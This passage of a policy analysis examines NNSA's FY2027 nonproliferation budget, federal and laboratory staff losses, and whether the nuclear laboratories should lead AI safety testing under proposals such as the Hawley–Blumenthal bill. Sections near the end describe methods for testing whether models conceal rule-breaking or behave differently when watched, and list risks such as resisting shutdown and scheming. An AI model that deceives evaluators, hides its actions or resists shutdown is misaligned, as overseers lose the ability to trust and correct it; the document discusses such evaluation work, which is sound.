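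The administration sent Congress its FY2027 budget request in April 2026. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, presented it to a Senate subcommittee on 29 April and said the agency's role in national security was greater than at any time since the Manhattan Project (Williams (2026), *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). Patty Murray, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked what the nonproliferation programmes needed and whether NNSA was following Congress's instructions for the FY2026 money. In its account of the hearing, *Senator Murray Presses Administration Officials on Trump Pitch to Bloat War Budget*, Murray's office accused the administration of "shortchanging" nonproliferation to pay for war, and presented weapons, not AI, as the competing use of the money.

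On 20 May the House appropriations committee voted 34 to 25 to approve a bill, H.R. 9022, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Pass Energy And Water Bill With Less NNSA Funds*. The bill would give nonproliferation $2,085 million, 13 per cent less than the administration requested and 12 per cent less than in FY2026. At 3 per cent inflation, that would buy 18 per cent less than the account bought in FY2025. The weapons account would get $22.1 billion, far below the request but 8 per cent above FY2026.

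Weapons and nonproliferation compete for the same money in this bill. Both are funded from the $35 billion that the committee had for defence programmes, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*. Compared with FY2026, the committee added $1.7 billion for weapons and cut $282 million from nonproliferation. The $1.2 billion that the administration wants for AI and quantum computing at the civilian laboratories would normally come from a separate $23.5 billion for non-defence work, so leaving that request out of the bill, as the House has signalled it would, does not free any money for nonproliferation.

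In the report that accompanied the bill, the committee also told NNSA to work with industry and universities in support of the Genesis Mission. The Congressional Research Service mentions no sum for this work. The work could still take up staff time, but the instruction is weak evidence that the committee cut nonproliferation to pay for AI, especially since the committee said it wanted to make foreign countries less dependent on the United States and to focus Global Material Security on its most valuable work.

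If the House figure became law and NNSA kept the whole $52 million increase for Nuclear Threat Science, the other programmes would have to lose $334 million instead of $282 million. The increase would cause about a sixth of their loss, and AI's share would be smaller still. But managers would have chosen directly between AI and the other programmes within one account, which would make the case for crowding out much stronger than it is now.

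The armed services committees of both chambers have voted to authorise the administration's request for nonproliferation, which leaves the cuts within it in place. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) shows that the Senate committee's bill authorises $2.4 billion for nonproliferation and an extra $74 million for weapons. Both committees also backed a change that would let NNSA pay the full cost of replacing caesium blood irradiators. That should help NNSA persuade the owners of the last 47 machines to replace them, but each replacement would cost it more while the programme's budget shrinks by a quarter.

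The Senate's appropriators published their own bill only in November, and the final sums for FY2027 were still unsettled in early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* continues funding until 11 December at the latest. Exchange Monitor's *Senate stopgap extends time for fiscal 2027 DOE, NNSA funding decisions* explains that a stopgap can also delay new projects and increases. Under this stopgap, NNSA would have neither the cut to material security nor the full increase for Nuclear Threat Science.

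### The arguments over the cuts

Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, argued that the House bill would make it harder to find, secure and dispose of nuclear material at a time of war in the Middle East (Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear lawmakers protest nonproliferation cuts during bill markup*). The committee Democrats' *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Summary FY27* also says the cut would leave Americans more exposed to nuclear threats. Neither argument includes an estimate of the added risk, which would be very hard to calculate. But a single successful attack could cost far more than the $135 million NNSA would take from Global Material Security, so even a small increase in risk could outweigh the saving.

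The administration has a reasonable case for sharing costs. A country that can afford to guard its own reactors shouldn't need American money indefinitely, and equipment is more likely to stay in use if local officials have a budget to maintain it. NNSA says its help has already led partners to fund their own anti-smuggling work, and that the programme has contributed to seizures of dozens of radioactive sources and hundreds of kilograms of nuclear material. If partners do take over the costs, NNSA can spend less without losing protection.

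Countries that can't or won't pay may be the ones where material is easiest to steal, and smugglers will look for the weakest border. NNSA plans to check whether partners keep up their security, which should help it notice failures, but that is of limited use without money to fix them. In its argument about foreign dependence, the House committee also leaves out that NNSA spends more than 95 per cent of the programme's budget through American laboratories and companies. A cut would therefore take work away from American specialists as well as help from foreign governments.

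Removing radioactive sources is easier to postpone than training and detector upkeep, because sources already removed stay removed, while a cut to upkeep or training could undo earlier work. NNSA's preference for permanent removal therefore makes sense, though the request would cut the radiological programme by about the same percentage as the smuggling programme. In FY2027 NNSA still plans to get rid of 700 unwanted sources, 600 of them in the United States, and to eliminate or replace 70 devices that use radioactive sources.

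Defenders can also point to the 31 per cent rise for counterterrorism. Much of it pays for things the country needs, including new equipment for the emergency team and the training it missed. However, response teams mostly start work after someone has obtained dangerous material. Although they can limit the damage, they are a poor substitute for guarding the material.

### The dispute over civilian science money

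The department's civilian research budget provides better evidence that AI has taken money from other work. According to reports in 2026, the office of Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, was diverting research funds to the programme. Gil denied it, and the disagreement is partly about what counts as diversion.

In the strongest sense, diversion would mean taking money that Congress had set aside for one purpose and using it for another without permission. Showing that would require a specific example, such as a research programme that lost money Congress had assigned to it. In a weaker sense, diversion would mean that officials used their ordinary discretion over projects to give AI a larger share, which they could do lawfully. Denying the first kind of diversion would not rule out the second.

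There is good evidence for the weaker kind. At least $170 million of the first Genesis awards came from the department's ordinary research budgets, though some of that would have gone to AI anyway. Each later round that Congress doesn't fund separately leaves less for researchers whose proposals don't involve AI.

A field may lose less than the full sum. When a fusion laboratory wins a Genesis award to build a digital twin of its machine, the money still goes to fusion research, though a fusion scientist who wanted to build a new magnet may have lost funding. Comparing the number and size of non-AI grants in each field before and after November 2025 would show how much funding other research has lost.

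Kratsios told Congress that the wider $5 billion for Genesis also comes from agencies' existing budgets. Total federal research spending is set to fall in 2027, so more money for AI must mean less for other work.

If Congress agreed to move hydrogen money into the $1.2 billion AI and quantum account, that would be a fairly clear case of crowding out. Even then, AI would not have caused the losses hydrogen researchers had already taken from cancelled awards. NNSA has proposed no comparable transfer from nonproliferation to AI.

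## Has AI taken staff from nonproliferation?

NNSA lost about 12 per cent of its federal staff between late 2024 and early 2026. A hiring freeze, buyouts and retirements caused the losses, and AI had almost nothing to do with them. AI work is more likely to compete with nonproliferation for the nuclear experts at the laboratories, who are contractor employees rather than federal staff. Few people have both the knowledge and the clearances these experts have, and NNSA wants them to evaluate AI models on top of their existing work.

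### How many federal staff has NNSA lost?

Federal employees choose projects, approve spending and check contractors' work, so losing one can hold up a whole laboratory team. Raw Story's *NY Times investigation exposes decimation caused by DOGE cuts* quotes Corey Hinderstein, a former head of NNSA's nonproliferation office, who compared work without federal oversight to giving a builder a vague idea of a room and walking away.

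The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted these employees in October 2026. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* reports that their number peaked at 1,991 early in FY2025 and had fallen by 236 by the second quarter of FY2026. *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post that gives more of GAO's figures, reports that NNSA had added a net 129 people in the years before the peak, so it must have had about 1,860 at the start of that period.

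The Department of Energy's *Federal Salaries and Expenses* request for FY2027 uses a different measure, full-time equivalents, in which two half-time employees count as one. It also includes staff at the Savannah River Site, whom GAO leaves out.

| Period | Federal staff | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | About 1,860 | Employees, calculated from later figures | Bureaucracy Times |
| Early FY2025 | 1,991 | Employees | GAO |
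| January–March 2026 | 1,755 | Employees | Bureaucracy Times |
| FY2025 | 1,967 | Full-time equivalents | Department of Energy |
| FY2026 | 1,846 | Full-time equivalents | Department of Energy |
| FY2027 | 1,992 | Full-time equivalents, requested | Department of Energy |

The FY2027 request roughly matches the peak in GAO's figures only if it includes 70 posts at Savannah River. Without them, it comes to about 1,920 posts, about 70 below the peak.

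NNSA was short of federal staff even before 2025. FedManager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff* reports that the agency's planned requests through FY2026 were about 200 posts below the need identified in a 2020 study. Another NNSA study put the best staffing level for FY2026 at 2,369 full-time equivalents, about 520 more than the agency had that year. NNSA may have overestimated its own needs, but the gap is large.

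None of these figures covers nonproliferation alone. In its request, NNSA divides its staff between headquarters and eight field offices, not between weapons and nonproliferation. Headquarters, which includes the nonproliferation office, shrank 7 per cent, from 1,375 full-time equivalents in FY2025 to 1,283 in FY2026.

At the Senate hearing on 29 April 2026, Senator Patty Murray said the nonproliferation office had laid off staff in 2025 and asked its head, Matthew Napoli, whether staffing had returned to its earlier level. Napoli replied that he was evaluating future needs and continuing to hire, according to Murray's office. He would probably have said so if staffing had recovered. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, told Murray he wanted to hire about 100 people across the agency, fewer than half the number it had lost.

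The FY2027 request would add 146 posts, but nonproliferation may not get many of them. Of these, 136 are for "nuclear modernization", a term NNSA mainly uses for warheads and the plants that make them. The other ten are for the department's offices in embassies abroad, which may help nonproliferation. NNSA doesn't assign any of the 146 to AI.

### Why did they leave?

On 13 February 2025 NNSA dismissed some 300 employees as part of President Trump's cuts to the federal workforce. It rehired almost all of them after public criticism, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired* (2025). In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, NNSA gave a figure of 27 probationary employees and said their jobs had little or no immediate effect on national security. The two figures are compatible if NNSA counted only the people it did not rehire.

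More people left through buyouts than through the dismissals. Under the government's deferred resignation programme, employees went on paid leave until an agreed departure date. At NNSA, 112 people took the offer, and 84 of them retired. Across the Energy Department, the programme cost at least $235 million in paid leave in 2025, according to GAO's *DOE Workforce*.

NNSA also stopped replacing most of the people who left. In response to presidential directives, it halted its workforce planning and limited hiring, although the government's hiring freeze exempted national-security jobs. During 2025, 256 people left and NNSA hired 35, two of them from April to June.

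The government shutdown also reduced working time. In October 2025, NNSA furloughed about 1,400 federal employees without pay and kept fewer than 400 at work. The furlough ended with the shutdown in November.

These measures were part of a government-wide reduction and were not about AI. According to AIP, the federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10 per cent and the Energy Department's by 15 per cent. NNSA's 12 per cent falls between the two. AI is also an unlikely cause because hiring had collapsed and departures had jumped before Trump signed the Genesis order in November 2025. Nor was money for salaries diverted to AI, since Congress raised that budget from $500 million in FY2025 to $525 million in FY2026.

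NNSA officials told GAO that they hoped to make up for lost staff with technology, including AI, though few employees know how to use it well and security rules restrict it in classified work. If NNSA left nonproliferation posts empty because it expected AI to do the work, AI would be displacing staff in a different way. But NNSA's request for 146 more posts suggests that it doesn't plan to do this.

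The losses have already weakened security. Officials told GAO that they had scaled back some oversight of how contractors protect nuclear material. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) also reports this as its main finding. One field office lost about 40 per cent of its staff who do this oversight. These staff check American weapons sites and don't work for the nonproliferation office, but they also aim to keep bomb material away from thieves.

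The federal office that oversees Los Alamos National Laboratory had funding for 97 employees but only 76 on staff in early 2025, according to *DOGE cuts reach key nuclear scientists, bomb engineers and safety experts*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Deccan Herald. The office lost staff just as the laboratory was putting OpenAI's model on a classified supercomputer. The cuts may therefore have weakened federal supervision of AI, and that effect may be larger than any reduction in federal staff caused by AI.

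### The shortage of weapons experts

A weapons designer who was 30 at the last US nuclear test, in 1992, turned 64 in 2026. Younger designers have had to learn from simulations, small experiments and older colleagues. NNSA can hire a talented physicist quickly, but the physicist then needs a Q clearance, which gives access to weapons secrets and can take many months to get. After that, the physicist may need several more years of classified work before being able to judge an unfamiliar design alone.

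The same knowledge helps an expert assess an improvised bomb, a foreign weapons programme or a chatbot's advice. Napoli told the senators that a country needs its own weapons programme to understand another's. Many of the people he relies on therefore learned their skills on American warheads, and they are also in demand for weapons work.

AI is one of several growing demands on nonproliferation staff. In its FY2027 nonproliferation request, the Department of Energy also wants more studies of foreign weapons, faster security assessments of new reactors and more forensic experts who can respond to an attack. It expects the emergency team's planned and unplanned operations to keep increasing.

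The number of people who can do this work isn't public. If the laboratories had 200, to use an invented figure, the 25 needed to test 30 AI models a year in the earlier example would be an eighth of the group. If automated tests narrowed down the models first, five people would be enough, and the laboratories' other work would hardly suffer.

An annual average can hide short periods of heavy work. AI companies decide when to release their models, and a release could come in the same month as a smuggling case. Managers would almost certainly deal with the smuggled material first. AI testing is therefore more likely to displace work without a deadline, such as training, research and teaching younger colleagues, and the damage would take years to show.

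Losing staff to AI is probably not why the emergency team postponed training in FY2026. The team's budget fell that year, and NNSA says the programme that runs it is working at a "heightened operational tempo".

### New experts or borrowed time?

NNSA says in its FY2027 request that it wants to "develop and retain experts" who can apply their understanding of nuclear science to AI. It doesn't say how many people it will hire or list a separate cost. The wording suggests that nuclear specialists will learn about AI, which makes sense because a computer scientist would need much longer to learn weapons design. NNSA also says that Nuclear Threat Science, the subprogramme responsible for this work, will rely on "seasoned technical staff", which rules out new recruits.

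At first, then, AI evaluation will mostly use the time of experts who already work on nonproliferation. The subprogramme's proposed $52 million increase could pay for replacements. At $500,000 a year per expert, a tenth of the increase would cover about ten people. The laboratories could hire ten junior physicists to take over the evaluators' simpler tasks. Nonproliferation would then lose some experienced people's time for a few years but end up with more experts.

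Without replacements, nonproliferation programs would lose the experts' time for as long as the testing lasts. Some of that time would still benefit nonproliferation, because an expert who has seen what a model can explain to a novice will be better at judging what a terrorist group might manage. That benefit is greatest for the first few models an expert tests and probably small by the twentieth.

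### AI jobs and pay

The laboratories have also created AI jobs outside model testing. Los Alamos has a National Security AI Office, Oak Ridge has an AI security centre, and the laboratories lead many of the Genesis projects. Most of these jobs are for computer scientists or specialists in fields such as fusion and materials, so they probably take few weapons designers away from nonproliferation.

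Data scientists are easier to move to AI projects. Someone who trains models to find hidden nuclear plants in satellite images could join a Genesis project with little retraining and might not need a clearance. If AI is drawing people away from nonproliferation, it may be drawing those who build AI detection tools first, but the laboratories don't publish figures that would show this.

AI companies also compete for technical staff. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) found that intense competition from other agencies and private employers made it hard for NNSA to recruit and keep federal staff. NNSA offered incentive payments but did not regularly measure whether its efforts worked. Most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, and the leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more. The contractors that run the laboratories have more freedom over pay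 but would struggle to match that pay.

AI companies can immediately use the skills of physicists who write simulation codes for large supercomputers, so these physicists get more offers than plutonium chemists do. Neither group is allowed to take classified knowledge to a new employer. AI companies may also want a few nuclear experts to advise on safety. Hiring them could help AI safety but leave the government with fewer people to test AI models.

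Congress may let NNSA continue its trial of pay bands, which replace the usual narrow federal salary grades with wider ranges and link raises to performance. The House Armed Services Committee's bill would extend the trial through 2032, and the Senate committee's would remove its time limit, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither change would raise pay at the laboratories, where most of the technical experts work.

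There appear to be no public figures on how many nuclear specialists have left for AI companies. Three-quarters of the NNSA federal staff who took the buyout retired, so better offers from AI companies probably explain few of those departures. Kyle Fowler, a senior official who had directed the uranium enrichment programme, left for NATO.

### Training new experts

The Nonproliferation Stewardship Program is NNSA's main effort to rebuild nuclear skills at the laboratories. It gives people practice with the processes a foreign weapons programme would use, such as enriching uranium, converting it from one chemical form to another and working with plutonium. In one pilot project, older specialists in uranium conversion will pass on what they know before what NNSA calls "the permanent loss of critical expertise". The programme will recruit a fourth group for its leadership course in FY2027.

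The programme's budget would rise from $162 million in FY2026 to $174 million, but NNSA says the whole increase is for the centrifuge-modelling computer at Oak Ridge. If the programme paid the machine's full $25 million price, it would have about $149 million for everything else, 8 per cent less than in FY2026 but well above the $125 million it received in FY2025.

NNSA also plans to spend $4.5 million of nonproliferation money on its Graduate Fellowship Program, which gives graduate students and recent graduates a first job in nuclear security. Four groups of universities, including one working on nuclear forensics, will do research with the laboratories and train future staff.

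A newer AI fellowship is much larger. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced a four-year doctoral programme for about 100 students, who will learn AI alongside a science or engineering subject. The department plans to spend $20 million in FY2027 and up to $100 million in total, if Congress provides the money, according to its *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026). Each student will spend time working at a national laboratory or research facility and at a company.

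Some of these students may go into nonproliferation, where people who understand both nuclear physics and AI would be very useful. But the fellowship doesn't focus on nuclear security, and the first fellows will not finish until about 2031. The company placements may also lead some straight into industry.

The contrast is sharper in the weapons account, which had $100 million for academic programmes in FY2026. NNSA requested nothing under that heading for FY2027. The money supports research and training at universities, where the weapons laboratories find some of their recruits. NNSA may have moved some of the work to other budget lines, and the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to authorise more than the agency requested. The AI fellowship comes from the department's civilian science office, so there is no sign that this money went to it. Still, the department proposed to end a budget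 for training nuclear scientists in the same year that it started funding AI training.

### What would show that experts' hours have moved to AI?

The laboratories probably have the best evidence, because their staff charge working hours to projects. NNSA could identify the people qualified to judge weapon designs and add up the hours they charged to improvised devices, foreign programmes, emergency training and AI from FY2023 onward. If the totals were too sensitive to publish, NNSA could show them to GAO or to the committees that set its budget.

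A rise in AI hours would not by itself prove that AI had crowded out other work. At Pacific Northwest, for example, the request would leave nonproliferation funding $31 million below its FY2025 level, enough to pay about 60 people at $500,000 each. If some of them moved to Genesis projects after their funding ended, the new work would have kept them employed. But nonproliferation would have lost staff to AI if managers moved them while their projects still had money. The transfer dates would help distinguish the two cases.

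NNSA would also need to know what work went undone. Signs would be a growing backlog of threat assessments, training postponed because instructors were testing models, or nonproliferation jobs left vacant after their holders moved to AI. If staff spent more hours on AI and none of these problems got worse, the laboratories had probably found enough spare time or replacements to cover the work.

NNSA needs to know how many experts it requires before it can decide how many it can spare. In 2024 the agency drew up a 20-year plan for its scientific work that ranked 46 investments in buildings and facilities (GAO, *National Nuclear Security Administration*, 2026). GAO has since urged it to complete a full workforce analysis as well (Edwards, *GAO Urges NNSA to Assess Workforce Needs, Update ST&E Facility Investment Plans*, 2026). GAO is due to publish a separate review of NNSA's workforce planning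 in early 2027 and could use it to ask for the hours charged to AI.

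## Should the nuclear laboratories have a larger part in AI safety?

The laboratories are the obvious place to test AI models for nuclear danger, since no company or civilian agency has both the secrets and the people who understand them. The case for putting them in charge of AI safety more widely is weaker, because the Energy Department now promotes AI on a large scale and many of the risks that worry AI safety researchers have little to do with nuclear physics. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed giving the department most of the responsibility for AI safety, but Congress had not passed their bill by early December 2026.

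### The case for the laboratories

Senators Manchin and Murkowski made much of the case for a larger role in AI safety in their 2024 bill to fund AI at the laboratories, the *Department of Energy AI Act*. In its opening findings they cited more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, decades of experience building the country's largest computers, and data on nuclear deterrence that they called the foremost in the world. They also wanted the department to run a programme to evaluate and reduce AI risks, covering nuclear secrets, malware, and models that deceive their operators or act against people's intentions.

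That bill's funding suggests that safety was a lower priority than research. The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year, including at least $240 million for training staff and another $240 million for research centres, but it set no minimum for the risk programme. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) now lists the bill as defunct.

In a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Blumenthal emphasised independence: "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A company that finds a serious fault in its own model may have to delay a release and lose sales, whereas a Livermore physicist's salary doesn't depend on the test result.

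The laboratories' work on ageing warheads is another argument for giving them a larger part. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories have to judge whether the warheads would still work, without being allowed to explode any, and the law requires teams of experts to challenge their conclusions. AI evaluators also have to rely on incomplete tests, because they can't try every prompt or every task an agent might meet. They could usefully have rival teams look for mistakes too. But weapons physicists can check their judgements against past nuclear tests and well-understood physics. AI evaluators have nothing comparable, and an AI system, unlike a warhead, may behave differently when it is being tested.

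### Who could check secret results?

If the department wrote the tests, ran them and kept the results secret, outsiders could not tell whether it had missed a danger or exaggerated one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this criticism of Trump's June 2026 order on testing AI models for cyber abilities. Under that order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors.

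Outsiders with security clearances can still check secret work. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small agency separate from the Energy Department, to examine safety at the weapons plants. Its staff can see classified work, and it publishes recommendations that the department has to answer. A similar board could review AI tests and publish how many models the department had tested, how long the tests took and whether the developers had corrected the faults.

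Many AI tests also don't need to be secret. A test of whether a model lies to its user involves no Restricted Data, and university researchers could repeat it if they had the method. A weapons laboratory might still classify the test out of habit, or because its testers work on a classified network. Any law that gives the laboratories a wider role would therefore need to make publication the default for tests that reveal no weapons information.

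### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress has dealt with a conflict between promoting and judging a technology before. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and decide whether those plants were safe enough to license. By the early 1970s, the division that was developing a new kind of reactor also controlled much of the commission's safety research. The regulatory staff complained that the division neglected questions about the reactors companies were already building. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories, including Oak Ridge, said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed.

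In 1974 Congress voted to split the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing. Research and weapons went to another agency, which became part of the new Energy Department in 1977. The department thus inherited the work of the side that promoted nuclear power, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give it a mix of duties similar to the one Congress split up. The energy secretary would run the Genesis Mission while testing models made by companies that supply the mission.

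The comparison is limited because the Atomic Energy Commission could refuse a licence, while the department would mainly test models and report what it found. A bad report would embarrass Genesis less directly than a refused licence embarrassed the nuclear industry. The laboratory scientists who spoke up in 1972 also show that people inside an agency that promotes a technology can be good critics of it. But the agency's leaders controlled the research money, and AI evaluators would have the same problem if they depended on the managers of Genesis for their budget.

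Moving the tests to the Commerce Department would reduce the conflict but not remove it. The department promotes American business, and its standards agency, NIST, which houses the government's AI testing centre, joined Genesis in August (NIST 2026). NIST's part in the programme concerns AI for manufacturing and critical infrastructure. Fully repeating the 1974 split would require giving the tests to a body with no role in promoting AI.

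### Depending on the companies under test

The laboratories increasingly need the companies whose models they would evaluate. "We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson in November 2026, giving this as a reason partnerships matter. The Genesis consortium had grown to around 70 organisations by then.

One company can have several roles. Anthropic has introduced Claude at Livermore and built the nuclear classifier with NNSA, and it relies on NNSA's experts to judge its models. Under its Genesis partnership, it hopes to provide a team of engineers who would build AI agents for the department's highest priorities. A laboratory that reported a serious danger in Claude might worry about losing tools and help that its scientists use every day.

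Governments manage similar conflicts of interest elsewhere. An air force with only one supplier can still inspect its aircraft strictly, as long as the inspectors don't answer to the officials who negotiate the purchase. The laboratories could separate their evaluators from their partnership managers in the same way. Compulsory testing would also help, because a company could no longer respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model.

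The Federation of American Scientists proposes a stricter separation for cyber tests. It wants the Defense Department to use research centres it already sponsors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres' sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories have the same legal status, but the argument is harder to apply to them because of their Genesis partnerships.

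### Testing for deception and escape

Weapons designers can tell whether advice about plutonium is right, but that skill is little help in finding out whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. To study this, researchers might give an agent a routine office task, leave it an easy way to break a rule, and see whether it conceals what it did. They then vary the signs that someone is watching and compare the results. They may also look inside the model for activity that accompanies deception. This work calls for machine-learning researchers, and having a Q clearance does not improve their ability to do it.

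An aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee made a similar distinction, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The aide said that "you need national security expertise" to test whether AI can help with nuclear or biological weapons, but that outside testers might have the expertise to study agents that deceive their operators and escape.

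Oak Ridge already studies attacks on AI systems, and the laboratories could hire the researchers they lack, though they would be competing with AI companies that pay far more. They would start with no advantage over the Commerce Department or a good university group. Their secure computers, which have no internet connection, would be a sensible place to test an agent that might try to escape, but that is a better reason to lend out the computers than to give the laboratories all of the safety work.

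### What happens when presidents change?

Testing at the laboratories has depended heavily on who is president. Biden ordered it, and Trump rescinded the order. FedScoop presented the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as a contrast to Trump's move away from Biden's approach to AI safety.

A law would be harder to reverse than an executive order, but a president could still appoint an energy secretary with no interest in the programme and request little money for it. The Commerce Department is just as exposed to a president's priorities, and its AI centre has had three names since 2023. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's members serve fixed terms, which should give them more protection, yet Trump dismissed one in June 2025. It would probably be safest to write the duty to test into law and require regular reports to Congress, so that lawmakers would notice if the work stopped.

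### What the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would do

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. Hawley has since said that the administration already does some testing informally and that he wants to "put a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The bill would go much further than that description suggests.

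The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up an evaluation programme and would require every developer of an "advanced" AI system to take part. The bill defines such a system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Argonne's planned Equinox machine, with 10,000 chips, would need about four months to reach that total if each chip carried out 10¹⁵ operations a second.

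The department would collect data on how likely each system is to cause several kinds of harm:

- loss of control, such as a system that resists shutdown or pursues goals its designers did not intend
- scheming, in which a system deceives people about its abilities or aims
- use as a weapon by foreign states or terrorists
- threats to critical infrastructure
- serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition or the labour market

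Some of these categories are too broad. "Loss of control" includes any behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions, so a chatbot that wrote 300 words when a user asked for 200 could qualify. Effects on the labour market depend on how thousands of employers use a model, which no laboratory test can measure. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that both sponsors mentioned workers and civil liberties when they launched the bill, which may explain why the list goes so far beyond security.

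The testers would have unusually good access, because a company would have to hand over its code, training data, model weights and training details on request. Testers could then measure a model's knowledge without its refusals getting in the way. The department would also use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, bring in independent assessors for classified work. But if it collected the weights of every leading American model, it would become a very attractive target for spies.

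A company that refused to take part could not release its system, even as a free download. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Firms that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing could afford the minimum, though the bill sets no maximum.

The bill sets no standard that a model must meet. A developer has to join the programme and supply what the secretary requests, but it may then release its model even if the department's report describes serious dangers. The bill also sets no time limit for finishing a test and doesn't state clearly whether a company must wait for the result. These gaps make it less of a licensing system than its penalties suggest. Its main purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules.

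Within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licences and monitoring of AI chips. The department would update the plan every year. It would also have to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for dealing with artificial superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

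The computing threshold may become outdated before then. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, so a system below 10²⁶ operations could eventually be as dangerous as those above it. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The bill would probably also not cover models that the laboratories build for their own classified work, because it covers systems meant for commerce.

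The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed it as a proposal in February 2026. The sponsors were pressing for a vote in September, when House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and Trump called warnings of an AI takeover a hoax. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it since. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

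### Making Genesis permanent

Gil wants Congress to put the Genesis Mission into law so it can outlast the administration. Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah had already introduced a bill to do so on 2 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. The only operative sentence in U.S. Congress' *GENESIS Act* (2025) would give the order "the force and effect of law". Gil hopes for support from both parties, but AIP's *GENESIS Act of 2025* (2025) lists two Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats.

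Kennedy's bill contains no safety duties of its own. The White House order protects the platform from outsiders but does not require anyone to test its models for danger, and the energy secretary's annual report need not mention dangerous abilities. Passing the bill would protect the programme from a future president, but it would not require such testing or reporting, or provide any money.

A law on Genesis would still be a good opportunity to add such a duty. Congress could work from Manchin and Murkowski's 2024 draft, which combined a research programme with a risk programme. It could, for example, require an outside test before an AI agent gained control of a robotic biology laboratory. Gil needs Democratic votes, which gives lawmakers who want such rules some bargaining power.

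### Commerce in charge, with the laboratories under contract

Several lawmakers would put the Commerce Department in charge instead. The Frontier Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Trahan said it would place responsibility at Commerce, "out in the open where the public can see it". In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that NIST set compulsory standards and that government and outside groups test models continuously. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the committee that has the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, so her preference for NIST may make that bill harder to advance.

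| Proposal | Who would lead | Duties for AI developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | Energy Department | None; mainly directed at government | Defunct |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Energy Department | Join tests and supply data, code and weights | No vote known |
| GENESIS Act, H.R. 6360 | Energy Department | None | No vote known |
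| Young–Cantwell bill, S. 3952 | NIST's AI centre | None; testing standards would be voluntary | No vote known |
| Frontier Act | Commerce Department | Publish safety frameworks | No vote known |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Meet standards, accept tests and report incidents | Principles only |

None of these proposals would stop the Commerce Department from hiring the laboratories. Its AI centre could set the standards, deal with the companies and arrange tests for deception, and pay NNSA's experts to carry out the nuclear tests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has worked this way for decades. It decides whether a reactor is safe, but Sandia develops the computer program the commission uses to study severe accidents. The law already lets NNSA's laboratories do AI work for outside agencies on similar terms.

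This arrangement would keep the evaluation of models separate from the management of Genesis. The centre could also choose another contractor if a laboratory grew too close to a company. However, its officials would need security clearances to question a nuclear finding. Without them, they would have to accept a summary, much as Anthropic does now. Passing models and results between two departments would also take time. The centre's chemistry benchmark with Scale AI was published 20 months after the partnership was announced, and companies can release several generations of models in that time.

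An Energy Department programme would avoid some of those delays, because the experts, secrets and computers already belong to one organisation. It would also start out stronger than the Commerce centre, which has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing research. But the Energy Department runs Genesis, and Congress could more easily strengthen the Commerce centre with staff and money than make the department a neutral judge. Commerce therefore seems the better place for general testing, with NNSA keeping a separate legal duty to test for nuclear risk. If Congress won't rebuild the centre, the Hawley–Blumenthal arrangement would be better than leaving the tests voluntary.

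### What would a larger role demand of the nuclear experts?

The 90-day deadline in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cause trouble immediately, because new recruits would take years to become useful. The programme would have to begin with experts who already have other jobs, many of them in nonproliferation or weapons work.

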